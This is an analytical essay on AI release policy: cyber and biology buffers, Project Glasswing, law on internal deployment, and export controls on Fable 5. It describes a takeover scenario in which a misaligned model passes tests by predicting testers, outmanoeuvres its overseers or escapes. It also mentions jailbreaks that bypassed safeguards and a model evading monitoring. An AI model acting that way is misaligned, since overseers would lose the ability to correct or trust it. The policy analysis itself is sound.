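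That precedent is only partly reassuring. Attackers who used the older tools to find a flaw usually still needed the skill to exploit it, whereas models such as GLM-5.3 can build a working attack on their own. Resilience also depends on governments that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as slow and badly coordinated. Their best reply is that nonproliferation is brittle, because if someone discovers a much cheaper way to train models, a country that relied on restrictions alone will be unprepared for the danger.

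Supporters and critics of restricting access disagree less than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restrictions might help in the short run. Toner has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open release by only a year or two. The value of such a delay depends on how soon open-weight models would catch up anyway.

### How far behind open-weight models are

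Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. Epoch had put the gap at about three months in October 2025, so open models have not been catching up overall. They are further behind in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the best of them, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

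These figures are less precise than they look. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the overall index, with a confidence interval of 148 to 159. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged DeepSeek V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier overall, twice Epoch's estimate of four months. One explanation may be that developers train their models with public tests in mind. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would roughly account for the difference between the two estimates. However, the outside services that run open models for private tests sometimes degrade their performance, which would exaggerate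 the gap.

AISI tested models' cyber skills by giving them five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and by having them carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the network attack, while the open models AISI tested in 2025 were six to ten months behind. The simulated network had no human defenders, so the results don't show how either kind of model would do against a well-protected company.

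Each of these gaps is the time between one model's release and another's. They leave out the time a closed model spends in internal use before its release, when a few people already know what it can do and could warn everyone else.

### How much warning defenders get

Suppose a company starts using a model internally at month 0 and releases it at month 4. If outsiders can reproduce its dangerous abilities only by studying the released model, and this takes 6.5 months (the middle of Epoch's range for cyber), open-weight copies arrive at month 10.5. Suppose instead that rivals working along the same lines reach the same level at month 8, whatever the company does.

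| How others get the capability | When it becomes widely available | Warning if defenders hear at month 0 | Warning if defenders hear at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| By copying the released model | Month 10.5 | 10.5 months | 6.5 months |
| By developing it independently | Month 8 | 8 months | 4 months |

If copies depend on the release, withholding the model for four months postpones misuse by four months. But defenders who first learn of the model at its release still have only 6.5 months to prepare, the same as if the company had released it on the first day. The delay gives them more time only if somebody tells them about the model before the release.

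If rivals get there independently, withholding the model buys no time at all, and secrecy halves the warning from eight months to four.

In practice, outsiders might be able to both copy the released system and develop the capability independently, and it would then spread by whichever route was faster. With the same numbers, an immediate release would lead to copies at month 6.5. Delaying release until month 1.5 would push the copies back to month 8, but a longer delay would not slow the spread further because an independent version would arrive in month 8 anyway.

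Events in 2026 look more like independent development, at least among the leading American companies. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which left far too little time to copy it. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on a range of cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

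Defenders without access to Mythos had 16 days' warning before a comparable model, GPT-5.5, went on sale, or 28 if they believed the leak in March. They would have had 58 if Anthropic had disclosed Mythos when its staff began using it. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so its release didn't make the capability available to everyone. Anthropic may also have needed part of those 58 days to find out what Mythos could do.

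It is less clear how much Z.ai relied on copying. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the cyber risk. That put their release in late August, less than three months after Fable 5 went on public sale. Fable 5's safeguards would also have made it a poor source for anyone trying to copy Mythos's hacking skills. Z.ai could still have learned from other companies' models.

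### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use the buffer. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic gave its partners up to $100 million in credits to run Mythos Preview and provided $4 million for groups that maintain open-source software. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By July, Mantell and Stewart had noted a spike in the number of flaws developers were disclosing, which suggests that AI was finding them on a large scale.

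Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) warn in *Beyond Glasswing* that AI speeds up the search for flaws much more than it speeds up repairs. Developers have to test each fix because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. If software maintainers had 10,000 flaws to fix and could fix 1,000 a month, 3,500 would still be unfixed when copies of the model arrived after 6.5 months.

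Published fixes can help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could use fixes published for the Firefox browser to build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Software companies therefore need to both write and deliver fixes faster.

The partners were also mostly large American firms. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities often run old systems and can't compete with banks for security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon think these organisations used to be fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but that this may change once attacks become cheap. An account with an AI company would help these organisations only a little, since a hospital needs people who can install a new tool without interrupting patient care. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools designed for such places and for engineers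 to install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and fix flaws in hospital systems.

When access is restricted, outsiders also can't easily check the developer's claims about the model, so it is hard to know how urgent the preparations are.

Ee and Kraprayoon proposed much the same kind of coalition a year before Glasswing, and they still think a head start is valuable. Glasswing seems to have made widely used software safer, which helps even people who have never heard of the project. But the release of GLM-5.3's weights was planned for less than five months after the project's announcement, which is very little time for a hospital that had to wait for somebody else's fix and then schedule its own update.

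Anthropic considers GLM-5.3 similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build attacks. Epoch's results may be less alarming. If the lag of six to seven months is measured from the model's August release, GLM-5.3 matched the public frontier of about February, before Mythos. In that case, Glasswing's partners still had some of their head start left when the weights came out.

Z.ai followed Anthropic's example by giving selected partners access before it published the weights. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. A two-week delay is too short for most organisations to fix anything, but a longer one would now be easier to ask for.

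### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both had told the US government promptly, but they did not publish their methods or the dates of the discoveries. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer forms of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

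The news had come out in pieces. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* traces the rumours to 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly withholding such discoveries. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers about other cryptographic results, which had no practical consequences for current systems. Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned of a "significant threat", while a joint statement with two other agencies described the threat as neither immediate nor widespread. According to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare confirmed that he had been briefed on something important but could not give details.

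Some critics blamed Anthropic's secrecy for the panic. The company had shared its results with a few cryptographers earlier in November before publishing them on the 30th, as Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. Knodel puts more of the blame on people who speculated instead of waiting for the disclosure. Both may have contributed, since people tend to speculate about a rumoured danger when they are told nothing about it for a long time.

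Withholding the methods harmed defenders less here than it would have harmed Glasswing's partners. Every software flaw needs its own fix, so a defender has to know exactly where it is. But an organisation can replace weak cryptography by moving to the newer standards, without knowing how the attack works. The companies could therefore pass on most of the useful warning without revealing the methods.

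They still revealed to attackers that there are weaknesses to find, and attackers may get hints from which algorithms well-informed companies abandon first. The discovery also resembles the independent case in the worked example. If two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, a third could too. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research.

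Replacing cryptography takes years. According to the Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish by the first half of 2027, but US federal agencies have until 2030, a deadline that an executive order had already brought forward from 2035. The article also quotes a security executive who warned that critical infrastructure and poorer organisations may struggle to move fast enough.

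Even a migration finished on time can't protect data that was copied beforehand. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If a hospital finishes its migration in 2030 and its records need to stay private for 20 years, the old encryption has to protect any records copied before the migration until 2050. For this kind of misuse, the buffer began to run out before the public knew about it.

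More than 20 outside cryptographers formed a group days before the announcement to assess such findings. The group has asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put in. The list of systems that resisted would be especially useful because it would help organisations choose a replacement while revealing less about how to attack the old ones.

### Why biology needs a longer buffer

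A company that has fixed a software flaw can send the update to millions of computers, while a new vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured, and given to people one at a time. AI can also search a company's code for the flaws an attacker would use, but learning that a virus could be made more dangerous doesn't protect anybody from it.

Attackers face more obstacles in biology too. They need materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text, and Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate defences on these steps. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, works whether the customer's plan came from an AI or a textbook. Toner's list of preparations also includes stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks, and vaccines that work against many strains. Screening could improve within months with political will, but a universal flu vaccine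 could take many years.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it couldn't rule out Claude Opus 4 significantly helping people with basic scientific training to make and use biological weapons. Adler took this as a warning that other developers would reach the same level within months, some of them without safeguards. He noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model only four months after OpenAI previewed it. He acknowledged that Anthropic might have overestimated the risk, or that laboratory materials might be a greater obstacle than expected.

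In Epoch AI's data, an open-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored higher overall than Opus 4 nine weeks after Opus 4 came out. The index doesn't measure biology separately, so this doesn't show that the Qwen model matched Opus 4 in biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. Without a comparable estimate for biology, nobody can say with much confidence how long that buffer is or whether it has already ended.

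This makes biology the strongest example for Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument. If the necessary defences take five years and open models are less than a year behind, resilience alone leaves a dangerous gap, and each extra year of restriction is very valuable. But falling costs affect biological capabilities as much as any others, so restrictions would probably be weakest in the later years, when slow defences would still be unfinished.

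### When restricted access postpones misuse

Restricting access to a model postpones misuse if attackers can't get the same capability from a rival or by theft. In the summer, SecureWorld's *Alert* argued prematurely that this condition no longer held for Mythos, because GLM-5.2 was already performing in the same range. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, and AISI's results put it close to Claude models from before Mythos. By late September, though, Anthropic had concluded that open models comparable to Mythos had arrived.

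If rivals are only weeks behind, a restriction mostly hides the danger from people who could have prepared for it. Anthropic avoided much of this problem by announcing Mythos when it gave its partners access, and again in December by disclosing the weaknesses without the methods. If a company restricted a similar model and told nobody, hospitals and banks would learn about the capability from a competitor's release or from an attack.

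If automated research let one company pull far ahead, rivals would take longer to match its models, and restricting access would keep their capabilities from outside attackers for longer, provided nobody stole the parameters. But the company's executives, and any government agency with early access, would have a capability that nobody else could match or even test.

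## Whether rules should attach to release or to internal use

A company that keeps a dangerous model to itself never triggers a rule that applies only at release. Laws in California, New York and the European Union therefore also cover internal use to some extent, but they require much less for it than for release.

### What the law requires

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
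|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |
| Computation used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Due by release | Public report on the model | Public report on the model | Detailed report to the EU's AI Office |
| Due for internal use | Public framework, confidential quarterly summaries | Public framework, confidential quarterly summaries | General framework; other duties uncertain |
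| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |

California's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By the day they make a new frontier model available to a third party, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's control. The duty probably also covers limited access for outside partners, who count as third parties, unless they get access mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

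For internal use, the company has to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public gets a report on each released model but only the general framework for unreleased models.

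Neither American law requires a company to get permission before it releases or uses a model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the company's plan. A company can be fined for breaking its own plan, however. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also protects some employees who report dangers, which may matter more than the fines.

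New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is worded much like California's law but gives the regulator more power. Large developers must register with an office in the Department of Financial Services. That office must approve any departure from quarterly reporting and can add its own reporting requirements. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. The act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

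Both states define a reportable incident narrowly. An incident qualifies only if it involves death, injury or the kind of catastrophe described above, or if a model deceives its developer to defeat its controls. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face in July apparently injured nobody, so it may not have met either state's definition.

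The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice sets out how to comply, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Signatories must consider risks throughout a model's life, guard against theft by insiders or by the model itself, and describe how they have used the model to develop others. It is less clear whether any of this applies to a model that never goes on sale.

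### Three gaps in the rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026) examined these laws and a proposed American federal one. The first gap it identified was unclear scope. California and New York require companies to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". A model may start as an experiment for ten researchers and end up writing most of the company's code, with no clear date when extensive use began.

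The EU AI Act exempts AI systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this exemption protects systems built to study safety, for example, but not the use of AI to speed up work on commercial models. It is also unclear whether the act's rules for general-purpose models cover internal use. Those rules apply once a company places a model "on the market", and one recital treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system to use. Internal models usually have tools and access to company code, so Kwon and Casper expect most of them to count as on the market, but nobody has tested this reading. Even if it is right, a company might avoid the rules by using the model only at its American offices.

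The federal bill that two senators introduced in September 2025 would have let the government demand code, training data and model parameters from any developer of advanced AI. But its ban on deploying models that break the rules would have covered only those that leave the developer's custody.

The second gap is that the laws are designed for a fairly stable product, but an internal model can change every day. A company might assess a model in January, train it on its own code in February, and connect it to other models in March. If the company considers each change minor, it may not have to update its assessment before the next quarterly report. Faster research makes this worse, because at ten times the ordinary pace, the three months between reports would contain two and a half years of ordinary progress.

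Kwon and Casper's third gap is that regulators can't ask about a model they don't know exists. New York's register will list companies, not their internal models, and both New York and California receive summaries instead of test data. Anthropic told the public about Model 2, but California's SB 53 required at most a confidential summary of the model's risks. By comparison, nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies have to submit their plans for trials before the trials begin.

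Duties could begin when a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Regulators would struggle to check this. A limit on the total computation a company uses to run the model would be easier to verify, but it might catch a harmless model used for millions of routine tasks and miss a dangerous one used sparingly.

Kwon and Casper also mention barring a company from releasing models until it fixes its internal practices, a penalty that could backfire. The company would lose sales, but its staff could keep using those models while the public fell further behind.

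### Ways to see inside

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes specific questions for companies to answer about any model that does privileged work, such as conducting AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems. This includes models that are also on sale, because a model with access to training code can do damage that it couldn't do in a chat window.

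The proposed disclosures fall into four categories. On capabilities, a company would disclose how its internal models differ from its public ones and how they score on tests of AI research. On usage, it would describe which tasks the models do, how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews. On safety, it would describe its monitoring and any attempts to defeat it. On governance, it would report who has access, which uses it forbids, and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

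Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing these answers could do harm. Details of how a company divides its computing power might reveal its research strategy or an unannounced training run. Rivals who saw it moving chips to internal research might do the same, so disclosure could speed up the race. A description of the monitoring system could help a thief, or a misaligned model, get round it. Companies might also examine themselves less closely if they had to publish whatever they found.

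They propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators in confidence. This should protect most trade secrets, since companies already publish some of the information. Outside scrutiny has also improved security. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

It is harder to know whether a report is true. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because false statements would remain on record. That seems optimistic for a company whose share price depends on its next release, especially when the fines are small. Outside evaluators can check some of the claims, but so far they have done so at the companies' invitation.

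In a guide published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues ask companies for an argument as well as information. A company would have to explain why neither the model nor a malicious employee is likely to cause serious harm, considering the means, motive and opportunity of each. For example, it might show that a model lacks the skill to sabotage research unnoticed (means), behaves well when it seems to be unwatched (motive), and can't change important code without review (opportunity). The company would also have to present the best arguments against its conclusion and update the report within 14 days if something undermined that conclusion.

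Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm to weaken first, because models keep becoming more capable. Monitoring and access controls, which limit a model's opportunity to cause harm, can also fail. Safety will therefore increasingly depend on a model's motive, which is the hardest of the three to measure. They also advise companies to compare an internal model's risks with those of models already available to the public. A company whose internal model is far more capable than public models would then need to provide more evidence that it is safe.

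### The case for holding a model back

None of these disclosure proposals settles when the public should get a model. The simplest argument for waiting until a model is shown to be safe is that a company can release it later but can't undo an attack. A flaw that affects one user in a million matters when hundreds of millions of people have access. The developer knows the model best and profits from selling it, so it seems fair to make the developer prove the model is safe.

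Testing before release also finds problems. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers unreleased versions of their safeguards, and the testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a whole class of safeguards at once. The companies then strengthened the safeguards, as Charnock and colleagues recount. Holding a model back can also lengthen the adaptation buffer, provided defenders know what is coming.

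No company can show that a model is completely safe. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so regulators would have to decide how much risk to accept. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A standard like this could make release decisions more consistent, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a model that the developer's own staff were already using.

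### The case against delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 note from the AI Futures Project, argues that delaying the public release of models may make the worst outcomes more likely. It focuses mainly on the risk of a takeover, either by an AI with its own goals or by a few people an AI obeys.

The argument for applying rules to internal use is that the decisive mistake may happen before release. In this scenario, a company's staff use a model to automate AI research. That model builds a more capable one, which builds another, until one of them could take over the world if the company released it. The goals of this final model depend on the model that built it. If that earlier model was misaligned, or loyal to a few executives, the company made the decisive mistake when it put that model in charge of research. Although the takeover would happen after release, testing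 each model just before release would be too late to prevent that mistake.

By the time the final model is ready for release, it may be too late to stop it. It might behave perfectly in every test because it can predict what the testers are looking for, or it might outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back. Competitors and governments would press the company to release something so useful. The model might also escape, or somebody might steal it.

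Delaying release has drawbacks too. It gives society less time to understand and respond to each advance, and it keeps the best AI in the hands of a few people. Outside researchers can't study it or use it to make AI safer. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few officials see the crucial advances in time to act. The note therefore recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

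The note concedes that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the near term. Its author is unsure about the effect over roughly one to five years, because early release also reveals risks and lets more people prepare for them. In the longer term, the author thinks delay is likely to make misuse worse. Keeping public models permanently behind internal ones might even be the best protection against misuse, since defenders would always have better tools, but companies would have to forgo a great deal of money for years. If they then abandoned the policy, public capabilities would jump suddenly, and everyone could be unprepared.

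Another drawback of early release, plausibly the largest in the author's view, is that rivals could use the model to speed up their own AI research. Companies can block this use, as Anthropic tries to do with Fable 5, but doing so also preserves their lead in AI research, the part of the internal-public gap that matters most to the argument.

The note proposes that companies release models able or nearly able to automate AI research before using them for that research, reversing the usual order. Problems would then appear first in lower-stakes work. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to keep Mythos Preview out of its AI research for the 105 days before the public got Fable 5, or release it much sooner, with weaker safeguards. A model that can automate AI research is also likely to be good at finding software flaws, so companies would have to choose between slower research and more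 misuse.

The argument is persuasive about where the most important decisions happen but weaker on what release would achieve. Americans' concern about AI barely changed between 2023 and 2026 while public models improved greatly, so giving people a better model doesn't guarantee they will demand action. Outside scientists and officials might gain more from access than voters would.

The note counts SB 53 among the rules that could delay release. Any delay is probably short, because a company can publish the required report on the day of release and may use the system card it would have written anyway.

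### Tiered access

Tiered access is meant to provide the benefits of release without giving everyone the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic, for example, offers Fable to the public and Mythos to approved organisations. The decision is then whether a particular group can be trusted with a particular ability, rather than whether a model is safe for the whole world.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that access for selected partners is a poor substitute for public release because it misses most of the benefits. That objection is much stronger against a programme like Project Glasswing, which gave the public no access, than against Fable 5, which anyone could use for most purposes.

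A more serious problem is that a company choosing the partners can favour its best customers, and a government can favour its friends. Even Britain's AI Security Institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Tiered access also doesn't restrict the developer's own staff unless the company or a regulator applies tiers internally too.

### Slowing development itself

The fourth position is that companies should slow the development of AI, whatever they do about release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for this in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called for common limits on developers.

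Slower development would reduce all the dangers at once. Criminals would have less to misuse, there would be more time to find out whether a model is trustworthy before it builds the next one, and one company would be less likely to get far ahead unnoticed. It would also narrow the gap between companies and the public without rushing any release. When OpenAI paused part of its training in August, both its staff and its customers had to wait.

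The limits have to be shared because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Anthropic gave this reason in February when it weakened its commitment to pause. Shared limits require companies and governments to check on each other. Inspectors can find a large data centre from outside, but they can't see better algorithms. A credible slowdown would therefore need at least as much access to companies' internal work as Charnock and colleagues propose, and probably access for inspectors whom the companies hadn't chosen.

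Limits could also preserve the leaders' advantage, since a newcomer couldn't catch up by moving faster. Whoever set the pace would have great power over the industry.

### The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to an official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

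The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer that evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The statement warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly every new release.

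The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

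Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic disabled it. The restriction was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it also left Glasswing's defenders without their best tool for at least two weeks.

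The order did apply inside the company, because American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. But it distinguished between employees by nationality, not by what they did with the model. A British safety researcher at Anthropic lost access, while the order did not stop an American colleague from using Mythos 5 to build its successor. Anthropic's statement does not mention whether American staff kept using the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that the order may have delayed internal use but didn't delay development. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who expected the order to drive Chinese-born researchers back to China.

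The second restriction was a request. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked the company to begin with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 and would approve access "customer by customer". Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The reported terms covered customers' access to the model, not OpenAI's own use of it.

Both cases support the worry that restricting release widens the internal-public gap, though the effect was small. Even if Anthropic's American staff worked throughout at twice the ordinary pace, 19 days would have put the public only about five weeks of ordinary progress further behind. The arbitrariness may have done more harm. According to CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's stumbles over AI policy showed the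 risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The government did gain a promise from Anthropic of earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. That access will help officials judge a release, but they won't necessarily learn from it how the company uses a model in its own research.

### Disagreements about facts and about priorities

Some of the disagreement over release is factual. Holding a model back prevents little misuse if rivals will soon sell something similar. The case for early release depends on whether outsiders would notice a danger the company missed, and whether anyone would act on the warning. People also disagree about how dangerous current models are. The AI Futures Project's note puts the risk of a global catastrophe from misuse of Mythos-level models quite low, while the Commerce Department treated a partial jailbreak as a threat to national security.

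Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose that delaying every new model by six months cut the chance of a catastrophic attack by one percentage point but raised the chance of losing control of AI by a tenth of a point. Whether to support the delay would then depend on whether losing control would be more than ten times as bad as the attack. Humanity would recover from an attack that killed a million people but might not recover from an AI takeover. However, the attack is easier to foresee, and some people reasonably give more weight to dangers they understand.

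People also disagree because they fear power concentrating in different hands. Someone who distrusts AI companies may want the government to approve each release, while people who distrust the government will see customer-by-customer approval as a way to reward allies and punish critics, particularly after the administration's public quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models. The export controls reflected a third concern, that foreign powers would get the technology.

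These priorities also affect what people want from rules on internal use. A confidential report to officials may be enough for someone worried mainly about misuse or loss of control, if those officials are competent and can act on it. It offers much less to someone who fears that executives and officials will use the technology together against everyone else, because only they would see it.
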